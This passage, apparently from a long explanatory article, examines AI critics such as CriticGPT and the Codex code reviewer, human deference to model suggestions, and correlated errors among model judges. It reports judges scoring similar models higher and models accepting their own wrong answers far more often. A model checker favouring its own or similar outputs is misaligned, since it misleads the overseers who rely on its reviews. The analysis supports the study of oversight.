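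When CriticGPT worked alone, adjusting its search setting could reduce spurious findings only by making its critiques less comprehensive. Trainers assisted by CriticGPT had fewer spurious findings than it did alone at a similar level of comprehensiveness. For a company, the main benefit of keeping a person in the process is therefore better precision, but this takes a skilled worker's time.

Whether an assisted critique is better depends on how much weight one gives to false claims. In the preference comparisons, assisted trainers beat unassisted ones 60.4% of the time, and CriticGPT alone beat unassisted trainers 62.8% of the time, so human corrections brought no gain on this measure. The results on invented problems are also the hardest to trust, because trainers agreed less about whether a problem was invented than about whether a critique mentioned the known bug. A trainer who can't follow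 a correct comment may count it as invented.

### The audit of "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues made one attempt to find errors that trainers had missed. They ran CriticGPT, without the search, on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first trainer had rated "flawless". Most of these answers contained no code, so they were unlike CriticGPT's own training data.

A person reviewed each answer in which CriticGPT reported a problem, with the critique in view. In 24% of those cases, the reviewer decided that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test, second trainers rated "flawless" answers without a critique, and only 6% got a similarly low rating.

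It is tempting to conclude that critiques make reviewers four times as good at finding errors. But the two groups of reviewers differed in two ways:

| | Reviewer sees no critique | Reviewer sees the critique |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Flawless" answers in general | 6% | not reported |
| "Flawless" answers that CriticGPT criticised | not reported | 24% |

Some of the difference is due to selection. If CriticGPT tends to criticise answers that really are worse, reviewers would give more of those answers low ratings even without reading a critique. The rest is due to the influence of the critique, which may alert the reviewer to a real error she would have overlooked or persuade her to mark down a good answer.

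Selection can account for the whole difference only under fairly extreme conditions. Unaided reviewers gave low ratings to 6% of all the "flawless" answers. Selection alone could raise that rate to 24% among the criticised answers only if CriticGPT criticised no more than a quarter of these answers (0.06 / 0.24) and caught every one that an unaided reviewer would mark down. McAleese and colleagues don't report how many answers it criticised, so nobody can rule this out from the published figures.

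A better test would use only the answers that CriticGPT criticised and show the critiques to a random half of the reviewers. Any difference between the two groups' ratings would then be due to the critiques. Experts would still have to judge the disputed cases to determine how many of the additional low ratings were justified.

The audit shows that CriticGPT was useful for choosing what to recheck. Reviewing 1,000 criticised answers with the critiques would produce about 240 substantially lower ratings, compared with about 60 from reviewing 1,000 random "flawless" answers unaided. The other 760 ratings wouldn't change much. McAleese and colleagues improved the selection by starting with the critiques that scored highest on the reward model, which raised the chance of catching a problem and lowered the rate of spurious findings. The audit doesn't give CriticGPT's recall, because nobody reported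 on a review of the answers it passed.

### Gaps between better critiques and a better chatbot

In RLHF, trainers choose the better of two answers, so a fuller list of bugs helps only if it leads to better choices. The researchers tested whether CriticGPT's critiques improved those choices, using hard programming-competition problems with hidden tests that showed which solutions worked. They gave trainers one solution that passed the tests and one that failed, along with a critique of each, and 20 minutes to pick the working one without running any code.

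The critiques didn't significantly help people choose between answers. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computing time. ChatGPT rarely solved these problems, so the researchers had to generate many solutions to get a working one, while the critic had only one attempt at each critique. The critic was also an early version without the search. The result therefore doesn't rule out that critics can help with such choices, but it is the paper's only test with an independent record of which answer was right. Saunders and colleagues also had people compare answers at first, then switched to listing faults because comparisons were harder to work with.

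OpenAI did not report training one chatbot with assisted ratings and another with unassisted ratings to see which wrote better code. The paper describes this test as ideal but too expensive, and assumes that catching more bugs will produce better training data. That assumption could be wrong if the critic introduces its own bias. A reward model can partly average out unrelated mistakes by individual trainers, but if a critic wrongly objects to the same coding style every time and trainers accept its objections, the reward model will learn to penalise that style. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after reading a spurious finding.

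Most of the tampered answers were short. They averaged about 400 tokens, and 95% had no more than 660, around a page of code. The critic saw only the largest block of code in each answer and no other files. Trainers planted bugs that can be traced to one place, whereas real faults can result from several parts of a program that are each reasonable on their own. Even in these simple conditions, the critic produced nitpicks and spurious findings at an absolute rate that McAleese and colleagues describe as quite high.

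A critic may also fail to report flaws that its underlying model could detect. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models judged whether a summary was flawed with how well they explained the flaw, and found no clear sign that larger models were closing the gap. McAleese and colleagues made a similar comparison, training classifiers to recognise tampered code, but the classifiers poorly predicted what a critic could find. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A company that used such a classifier to choose which answers a critic examines could therefore lose many correct comments.

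### The code reviewer that OpenAI deployed

OpenAI later added a critic to Codex, its coding system, which software engineers use to check code before adding it to a product. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes this critic. Maja Trębacz had earlier developed CriticGPT's search. Engineers aren't annotators, but their use of the critic provides evidence about how it handles longer code and whether people act on its comments.

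According to the post, CriticGPT influenced the new reviewer's methods but wasn't suitable for deployment because it was designed for simpler tasks. An engineer usually submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a large collection of files called a repository. Most earlier automated reviewers processed only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. This made them fast but unable to detect how a change affected the rest of the program. For instance, if an engineer changes a function to return a time in seconds instead of minutes, the new lines may be correct, but code in another file that still treats the result as minutes is now wrong.

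The Codex reviewer can read the whole repository and run code. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex*, it follows the dependencies between files and runs tests to check whether a change works. The reviewer can therefore test a suspicion before reporting it. CriticGPT couldn't do this because it could only read the code, even though the trainers who competed against it could run it.

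In the evaluation, experienced software engineers rated comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. It found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could also access the repository and run code. A version trained specifically for code review made even fewer incorrect or unimportant comments. The post charts these results but doesn't state the values.

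The engineers' ratings are uncertain. Trębacz, in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, said that even very experienced engineers find it hard to judge a comment on code that they don't maintain. Several times she had dismissed a comment on her own code and discovered only after an hour's investigation that it was right. The hired engineers may therefore have marked some correct comments as incorrect. A trainer who deletes a critic's comment after a few minutes could make the same mistake.

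OpenAI gave up some recall to improve precision because it reasoned that engineers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. Developers can adjust the balance with instructions that range from asking for only the most critical and certain problems to asking for as many findings as possible. These instructions have much the same effect as the length modifier in CriticGPT's search, but users can write them in plain English.

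Trębacz and colleagues strike a different balance when they automatically check a model's code during training. They try to catch as many potential mistakes as possible and tolerate more false alarms, since no engineer has to read them. These checks can also use additional information about the task, so they don't rely on guesses about what the programmer intended. A critic for annotators falls somewhere in between. The company pays people to read its comments, so it may tolerate more of them than an engineer would, but each false alarm still costs money and could lead to a wrong rating.

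The team gave the reviewer different amounts of computing time and tested it on bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. Even with a small fraction of the tokens needed to write the code, it found a large share of the serious bugs. More computing time mostly improved its confidence estimates and reduced false alarms. Since the test included only known bugs, it couldn't measure how many new ones the reviewer would have found with more time.

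By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI and every pull request within the company. When it commented on code at OpenAI, the author made a change in response 52.7% of the time. This is good evidence that engineers found many of the comments worth acting on, because they had to maintain the code and were presumably free to ignore the reviewer.

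However, the figure doesn't measure the reviewer's precision. As with the flags that Uber's annotators accepted, some of the changes may have been harmless edits to satisfy a mistaken comment, especially since Codex could write the edits for the engineer. The engineer might also ignore a correct comment because the problem is too small to fix or can wait.

More than 80% of reactions to the comments were positive, but that figure excludes people who didn't react. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer accepted pull requests later needed bug fixes. Catching more bugs before code is accepted would matter more than positive reactions, but they give no figures for this benefit and no comparison with similar code that the reviewer hadn't examined.

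OpenAI has also extended this approach to security. Help Net Security's *OpenAI joins the race in AI-assisted code security* (2026) describes Codex Security, which looks for vulnerabilities, tests them in an isolated copy of the software and suggests repairs. In some cases, it also produces a working demonstration of the attack. OpenAI first gave the tool to a small group of customers in 2025, under the name Aardvark, and released it more widely in March 2026. If CriticGPT could have produced such a demonstration for the "/safedir" function, it could have shown the trainer a forbidden file that the function opened, and she wouldn't have had to follow an argument about path names.

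Over 30 days, Codex Security scanned more than 1.2 million code changes and reported 792 critical problems and 10,561 high-severity ones. OpenAI presents the low rate of critical findings, under 0.1% of changes, as a sign that the tool produces little noise. But a low rate doesn't show that the findings are correct, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the share that engineers confirmed. OpenAI's user guide *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex* now lists code review and security review as separate services, and users can write review rules for each project.

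## How people respond to a model's review

Deference, which researchers also call over-reliance or automation bias, means accepting a checker's verdict without enough independent checking. Suppose a trainer is reviewing a solution to a chemistry problem with a checker's comments beside it. The checker flagged a correct step as an error and missed a wrong sign near the end. The trainer defers if she accepts the spurious finding because the comment sounds convincing. She also defers if she misses the wrong sign because she only examined the lines with comments.

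A reviewer can also rely on the model too little. If most of the comments she reads are false alarms, she may start dismissing all of them, including the correct ones. When only 14% of flags are real errors, as can happen in a carefully annotated dataset, a reviewer who dismisses every flag is right 86% of the time but finds no errors. Making reviewers more sceptical can both reduce deference and increase under-reliance, so average accuracy may not reveal either change.

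### Accepting wrong suggestions

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied how often people accept a wrong suggestion. They asked 2,784 crowd workers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and decided whether each statement was correct. The researchers had prepared the statements, so they knew which ones were wrong.

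Workers corrected 82% of the figures that contained a typing error and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31% of the figures that broke one of the task's rules, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company. So they usually caught mistakes they could see by comparing two numbers, but usually missed those that required understanding the rules.

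The 31% isn't necessarily due to deference, though. Every worker saw suggestions, so we don't know how they would have done without them. In another table the suggested figure was correct, but recognising this took some knowledge of emissions accounting, and only 21% of workers got it right. Most workers rejected that correct suggestion, which points to a difficult task more than to excessive trust.

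In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test at Google with professional translators, who evaluate machine translations by marking errors. The translators revised existing sets of marks without knowing whether the marks were their own, a colleague's or a model's. In one document per language pair, the researchers added false marks that labelled random words as major errors.

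The translators left 12.8% of these false marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German. Riley and colleagues had expected almost none. A few translators account for many of the unchanged marks. The median translator kept 8.8% in Chinese–English and 13.5% in English–German, while one English–German translator kept 78.8%. The researchers mixed the false marks with human ones, so the test measures deference to an existing review, whether a person or a model wrote it.

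### Looking only where the checker looked

A reviewer who rejects every false finding can still miss the problems that the checker missed. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 29 experienced developers, who wrote 72 reviews of small Java or Python programs. The researchers had planted 48 problems in the programs, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors. For a third of the reviews, the developers worked alone. For another third, they started from a review by GPT-4. For the rest, they received a review that the researchers had written themselves but presented as automatic, and it listed every planted problem.

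| | Working alone | With GPT-4's review | With the complete review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problems in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, across 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes taken (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |

GPT-4's reviews listed 8.8 problems on average, and the developers kept 7.1 of them, so they added only 4.7 of their own, compared with 7.7 when they worked alone. GPT-4 found 42% of the planted problems, but developers who started from its reviews caught no more of the planted problems in the end than developers who worked alone.

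Tufano and colleagues conclude that the model's review discouraged people from searching further. But the result could also be due to overlap between GPT-4's findings and the developers' own. If GPT-4 found only problems that the developers would have noticed anyway, they would reach 50% with or without it. If its findings had been independent of theirs, an equally thorough search would have brought them to about 71% (1 − 0.5 × 0.58). The actual overlap was probably between these extremes, but it can't be determined from the study.

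The location of the comments is better evidence of deference. Individual reviews covered about the same number of lines in all three conditions, but developers who started from the same automatic review tended to comment on the same lines as each other. Companies have several people review one item partly because reviewers look in different places, and they lose some of this benefit if the reviewers all start from the same list.

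The additional findings were also less important. Two outside developers rated the problems from 1 (optional to fix) to 3 (must be fixed). The average rating was 2.2 for the planted problems, 1.8 for other problems that people found by themselves, and 1.6 for other problems that GPT-4 found. GPT-4 suggested explaining some code that was already fairly clear, but missed a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16.

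The developers didn't save time, even with the complete review, because they had to read each comment and check it against the code. The apparent slowdown in the table isn't statistically significant, and neither is a small rise in their confidence. With only 24 reviews in each condition, the study could easily have missed real differences. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would find more than 42% of such problems. But a better review would also give people less reason to look elsewhere.

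Studies of translation show less of this narrowing. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), GPT-4 marked possible errors in German translations, and professional translators corrected the marks and scored each translation. The researchers corrupted some translations (one read "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never") and made sure that GPT-4's marks didn't cover the corrupted words.

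Translators who saw GPT-4's marks noticed the unmarked corruption more often than translators working alone (71% versus 56%), but they scored the corrupted version below the intact one less often (76% versus 86%). One possible reason is that GPT-4's marks had already lowered the average score of the intact versions from 79.5 to 75.8. The corruption was nonsense about squirrels, which is far easier to notice than a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning.

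The translators marked no errors in almost nine out of ten of the passages where GPT-4 had marked none. Zouhar and colleagues take this as confirmation that GPT-4 misses few errors, but the figure would also be high if the translators had stopped checking unmarked passages.

The translators in Riley and colleagues' study clearly kept searching for errors after seeing the models' marks. Without those marks, people marked 2.7 times as many errors as the two models. After people revised the models' marks, the total was roughly 2.5 to 2.8 times what the models had marked. They may have searched harder because the models' marks were so obviously incomplete. GPT-4's code reviews listed slightly more problems than a developer found alone, so they could have seemed complete.

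### Dismissing correct findings

Translators also accepted fewer of GPT-4's other marks after seeing a corrupted translation. They accepted 84% of the marks in documents just before a corrupted one and 73% in documents just after. Zouhar and colleagues see this as a sign that the translators were alert to mistakes. It could also mean that the translators began to reject good marks, since GPT-4's marks in the later documents were presumably no worse. Beck and colleagues cite research by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people turned against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it was more accurate than they were.

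Outside experiments, people rarely ignore a reviewer completely. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests, in which developers acted on many automated comments but reported that some were faulty or irrelevant. The pull requests took longer to close on average.

### Do people and models do better together?

A company could avoid all of these problems by using only people or only models. Using both makes sense if together they are more accurate than the better of the two alone, and often they aren't. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, found that combinations did significantly worse on average than the better partner alone. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan, where the authors work. Combinations did best when people were more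 accurate than the model on their own, and in tasks that involved creating something. MIT Sloan also reported that they often fell short in tasks that involved making a decision.

Reviewing annotations mostly involves making decisions, and models are increasingly more accurate at this than the people they assist. The results for CriticGPT fit this pattern, because trainers who used it wrote critiques that were no more comprehensive than those it produced alone.

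One solution is to give people only the items on which they are still better than the model. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tried this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They collected 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label served as the correct answer. An example, from an answer about why some lakes are green, is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae."

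The researchers trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check such sentences. The model split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web for each claim, selected quotations as evidence, explained what the evidence implied and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times for each sentence. A program discarded attempts with formatting errors, which left about 33, and the most common verdict among those became the model's answer. The model's confidence was the share of those attempts that reached this verdict.

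The model was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Crowd workers, who could search the web but had no help from the model, were right 75.1% of the time individually. Taking a majority vote of the five or six workers who rated each sentence raised this to 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for this vote, which is still below the model.)

Jain and colleagues then accepted the model's verdict wherever its confidence was above 0.62 and used the workers' majority vote for the rest. If 20 of 33 attempts call a sentence accurate, the confidence is 0.61, so people decide. This sent 280 sentences to people. On those sentences, the workers' vote was right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. The overall gain is

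gain = share of sentences sent to people × (human accuracy − model accuracy)

or 280/1,918 × 10.8 points, which is about 1.6 points. Accuracy over the whole set therefore rose from 87.7% to 89.3%, or by about 30 sentences.

This is an improvement over either the model or the annotators alone, but reviewing so few sentences limited the possible gain. The model made about 236 mistakes, and only 111 of them were among the 280 sentences that people saw. Even perfect reviewers would have raised overall accuracy to just 93.5%, because the other 125 mistakes were in the 85% of sentences that the model labeled without human review.

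The method also requires the model's confidence to match its accuracy, which isn't true of every model. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave one of the best results on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be slightly smaller on a new set. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also improved on the model alone, so the result doesn't depend on choosing exactly 0.62.

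### Verdicts, explanations and evidence

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the model could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They divided crowd workers into ten groups. One group worked without help. Eight saw different selections from the model's output, such as its search results, quotations, explanations, verdicts and confidence scores. The last group saw a debate, in which one output argued that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate.

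These are the results for individual workers on the 280 uncertain sentences. The 45% isn't in the paper, but it can be calculated from the other two figures in that row and the model's accuracy of 60.5%.

| What workers saw | Overall accuracy | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
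| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, explanation and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

Showing people the model's verdict with an explanation helped them more than any other kind of help when the model was right, but misled them badly when it was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy rose only slightly. Showing the verdict with a confidence score but no explanation also made people significantly less accurate when the model was wrong. The verdict alone had a smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant.

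Search results and quotations were the only help that raised overall accuracy significantly. They improved people's answers when the model was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. A quotation can be useful even when the model has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. However, the gain in overall accuracy had a p-value of 0.023, the lowest of nine comparisons. If none of the nine had a real effect and the comparisons were independent, the lowest p-value would still be this low about one time in five.

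The debate and the plain search results made so little difference that people may have ignored them. The debate was also twice as long as any other form of help, and the model had not been trained to argue for a given side.

These figures also suggest when a verdict might be worth showing. Suppose that the model is right on a share p of the items, and that people respond as they did in the table. Their expected accuracy is then

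- with quotations: 0.79p + 0.64(1 − p)
- with quotations, explanation and verdict: 0.86p + 0.45(1 − p).

Showing people the verdict gives the better result only if p is above roughly 0.74, but above about 0.76 the model alone is more accurate than people who see its verdict. Showing the verdict is therefore the best choice only in the narrow range between the two. This is a rough guide, since people may respond differently to easier sentences. A company may also want a person to make the decision for other reasons, such as being able to explain it to a client.

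### The effect of practice

The researchers ran a larger follow-up with several workers per sentence to measure how much the quotations could improve the whole system. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time on the 280 sentences, and their majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. Combining the majority votes with the model's verdicts on the other sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people had worked without help.

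But the 89.3% came from the first experiment, when the task was new to the workers. Everyone who had taken part before could join the follow-up, and many had already practised. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may explain part of the improvement.

A third round of experiments, which had its own unassisted group, suggests that practice mattered a great deal. Unassisted workers now judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. On the 280 uncertain sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the earlier unassisted group and 75.1% for the follow-up group with quotations. Better workers may also have been more likely to return.

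| Who judged the 280 uncertain sentences in the third round | Accuracy over all 1,918 sentences |
| --- | --- |
| People without help | 90.3% |
| People with search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| People with quotations, explanation and verdict | 89.3% |
| People with all of this and a confidence score | 88.9% |

The benefit of the quotations had almost disappeared. The full output with a confidence score now clearly lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences, from 74.1% to 70.0%. Sending those sentences to people still helped, since all four totals were above the model's 87.7%.

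A company that tests a checker with newly hired annotators could therefore find that it helps, and keep using it long after it has begun to lower their accuracy. Upgrading the model could have the opposite effect, so that a checker that had lowered accuracy begins to raise it. The model in these experiments is several generations old, and people might be more accurate than a newer model on far fewer sentences.

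### Ways to reduce deference

Asking reviewers to judge an item before they see the checker's findings should reduce both forms of deference, because they have to search the whole item themselves. Jain and colleagues cite research by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) showing that making an initial decision can reduce over-reliance. Tufano and colleagues recommend the same order for code review but didn't test it. The privacy project used it for its annotators, and the engineers who audited SWE-Bench Pro also formed their own view first. Neither project compared this with showing the model's analysis from the start, so it's unclear how much it helped.

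Judging first saves no time, because the reviewer does all the work of an unaided review and then reads the checker's comments as well. That may be worthwhile for a difficult expert answer, but it defeats the purpose if the company bought the checker to make reviews faster.

The DeepMind experiments more directly support showing reviewers evidence instead of conclusions, but the benefit was modest and didn't last. Every form of help slowed workers down, and search results and quotations were among those that slowed them most, perhaps because people opened the linked pages. The model's selection of evidence can also leave out the source that would have changed the reviewer's mind, so reviewers still risk looking only where the model looked.

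A company can also make it equally easy to agree and disagree with the checker. In many review tools, accepting a suggestion takes one click and rejecting it means typing a correction. Beck and colleagues tested the effect of this extra work by asking a random half of their workers to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. The requirement made those workers accept more suggestions, both wrong and correct, so their accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66% for the other half). Accepting more suggestions would do more harm in a project where missed errors matter more than false alarms.

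Hiding the checker's verdict from a random share of reviewers is mainly a way to measure how much reviewers defer to it. The unassisted group in the DeepMind experiments served this purpose, and without it nobody would have noticed how much harm the explanations did when the model was wrong. CriticGPT's audit of "flawless" answers lacked such a comparison.

To hide the checker's verdict from reviewers, the company needs to give them a mix of items that the checker flagged and items that it passed. If reviewers know that everything in their queue was flagged, they already know the verdict.

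The company could also insert known checker mistakes among the real findings. This works well for identifying people who defer too much. In Riley and colleagues' study, the median English–German translator would keep one or two of ten false marks, and the least careful would keep about eight. It is less clear whether the mistakes also make people more careful. Zouhar and colleagues' translators accepted fewer marks just after a corrupted translation. But Beck and colleagues started half of their workers with three correct suggestions and the other half with three wrong ones, and this made no meaningful difference to how the workers judged the next seven.

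A planted mistake can make reviewers more careful only if they notice it, so it may help to point it out afterwards. Too many planted mistakes could teach reviewers to dismiss the checker's correct findings. If a reviewer accepts a planted mistake, the company also has to remove it before it reaches the data.

Paying for accuracy has done little. Beck and colleagues offered a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate 10% of workers and saw no improvement, though the bonus was small and most workers had no chance of getting it. Jain and colleagues offered to double the hourly pay of anyone who got at least 80% right. Unassisted workers became more accurate on the sentences the model got wrong (from 61.4% to 67.1%), but workers who saw the model's explanation and verdict relied on them just as much as before. These workers had also read several warnings that the model could be misleading.

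People's attitudes to AI mattered more than money in Beck and colleagues' experiment. Workers who had expressed more negative views of AI a week earlier caught more of the wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall. But hiring reviewers on this basis would be risky, because four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong. Someone who rejected all seven without reading them would have scored 57%. In a project where nine out of ten suggestions are right, the sceptics' habit of rejecting good ones would cause many more errors, and they might well be the less accurate group.

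## Circularity between checker, labels and trained model

Suppose a company's chatbot is wrong about a tax rule, and the company uses it to check the human rankings that will train the next version. If a trainer prefers an answer with the same mistake, the checker passes the ranking. If another trainer prefers the correct answer, the checker flags the ranking, and she may change it. The next version then learns the mistake from labels that appear to be the trainers' own judgments. If the company tests that version on labels from the same process, the test will count the mistake as correct.

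This is an example of circularity: a model, or one similar to it, has shaped or approved the labels that are supposed to train or test it. Circularity can take four forms:

- Shared errors: the checker misses the same errors as the people or models whose work it checks.
- Label drift: labels move towards the checker's opinions.
- Inflated scores: a model gets a score based on labels that it influenced.
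- Writing for the checker: annotators learn to produce whatever the checker passes.

A project can have one of these problems without the others. For example, a checker with strong biases of its own can shift labels even if it shares none of the annotators' mistakes. Researchers have measured shared errors between models many times, and a controlled experiment has shown both label drift and inflated scores, but there is almost no evidence about annotators who write for the checker.

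### Errors that the person and the checker both miss

Suppose that a human reviewer misses 40% of the errors in a dataset and a checker misses 20%, and that an error stays in the data only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, 8% of the errors stay (0.4 × 0.2). More will stay if the errors that fool the person also tend to fool the model. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures this kind of overlap with the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation applied to yes-or-no outcomes. If the person misses a share a of the errors, the checker misses a share b, and the correlation between their misses is φ, then

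share that both miss = a × b + φ × √(a × (1 − a) × b × (1 − b))

With a = 0.4 and b = 0.2, the square root is about 0.196, which gives these results:

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 0.61 | 20% |

At a correlation of 0.5, adding the person to the checker reduces the missed errors only from 20% to 18%, whereas multiplying the two miss rates would give 8%. With these miss rates the correlation can't exceed 0.61, because at that point the person misses everything the checker misses. Deferring to the checker also raises the correlation, since a reviewer who looks only where the checker commented will miss whatever it missed.

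Few studies have measured this correlation between people and models directly, but the fact-checking study at Google DeepMind allows a rough estimate. On the 280 sentences the model was unsure about, unassisted workers were only about ten percentage points less accurate when the model was wrong than when it was right, which implies a correlation of about 0.1 between their errors and the model's. The low correlation is encouraging, but the estimate leaves out the sentences on which the model was confidently wrong. Some of those may be popular misconceptions, which people would get wrong too.

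The correlation is probably higher when the checker has learned from the same annotators. In confident learning, for example, if the annotators misread an instruction throughout the dataset, the classifier will learn the misreading as part of the task and won't flag it anywhere.

### How similar models' mistakes are

Overlap between different models' mistakes matters for annotation too. Models generate the chatbot answers that trainers rank and the text that some annotators paste. A company may also run several checkers, hoping that each will catch what the others miss.

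Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, the rate was 60%, compared with a third if models picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, which mostly had ten options per question, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

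Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* using a different measure, CAPA, which has the same form as Cohen's kappa. Observed agreement is calculated from the probabilities that two models give to each option, and expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models would. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

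Goel and colleagues also tested how this affects judges, which are models that score other models' answers. Nine judges marked the written answers of 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which does better on these questions. After controlling for accuracy, they found that all nine judges still gave higher scores to models more like themselves, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. This doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher scores. They point out that showing this would require making a model less similar without making it worse.

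Kim and colleagues found a related pattern when they marked models' answers against a judge's own answers instead of the answer key. This method overrated models that were less accurate than the judge, because it counted the mistakes they shared with the judge as correct. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions the judge had got wrong. A checker that solves the problem again could have the same effect on annotators, passing average ones who make common mistakes and flagging an expert where she knows more than the model.

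Recent models show large overlaps. Kohli had nine models from seven families label 1,000 sentence pairs as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and took the majority of 100 human labels as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

The nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, calculated as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39). All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent models with the same accuracy would all be wrong on fewer than one. Even when the nine were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time. In about half of the errors on those 51 pairs, a model called the pair contradictory when most people didn't, so the models seem to share a lower threshold for contradiction. Some of these labels may be legitimate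 minority readings.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on 400 pairs of chatbot responses where the better response was known. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of the pairs, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

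Each of these models made only about 30 errors on the 400 pairs, so the estimate is rough (the 95% interval runs from 0.42 to 0.68). Some of the overlap could also come from wrong reference labels. If 3% of the labels were wrong, good judges would all be marked wrong on those same pairs. For judges with an apparent error rate of 8% and otherwise independent mistakes, this alone would produce a correlation of about 0.36. Hossain and colleagues report that wrong reference labels hardly change their main estimate, but that estimate comes from ten weaker judges that were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few bad labels made little difference. Wrong labels could also explain part of the finding that better models make more similar mistakes.

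Faulty answer keys are a less likely explanation for models being lenient with their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six small open models questions about medical images, then had each model judge the wrong answers from all six without telling it which model had written them. Each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if it had written the answer itself. An annotator who pastes an answer from the same model that later checks it would benefit from this leniency.

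### Suggestions that move the labels

The most direct evidence of label drift comes from an MIT experiment in July 2025. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 crowd workers to label quotes from community conversations, and collected over 7,000 annotations. Two hundred quotes came from discussions in New York about health and vaccination, and 200 from discussions in Boston before a mayoral election. Workers chose from a fixed list of themes, such as "Not wanting to get the virus" or "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

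In the control group, workers saw only the quote and the list of themes. For the New York quotes, three other groups also saw labels from GPT-4. One group saw them as a list of suggested tags, one saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and one saw them already highlighted in the form. Another group saw a list from Llama 3.1 70B. The team then repeated the control and plain GPT-4 list conditions with the Boston quotes.

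Schroeder and colleagues had predicted that suggestions would make people faster, but they didn't:

| What workers saw | Average seconds per quote |
| --- | --- |
| New York, no suggestions | 54 |
| New York, list from GPT-4 | 78 |
| New York, list from GPT-4 with AI disclosed | 79 |
| New York, GPT-4's labels highlighted | 66 |
| New York, list from Llama 3.1 | 91 |
| Boston, no suggestions | 72 |
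| Boston, list from GPT-4 | 84 |

The assisted groups may have spent part of the extra time answering a question that only they were asked, about how helpful the suggestions were. Most assisted workers felt more confident in their answers and believed they understood the task better. Yet they did no better or worse than the control group on quotes with an obvious label, which the team had included to test basic understanding.

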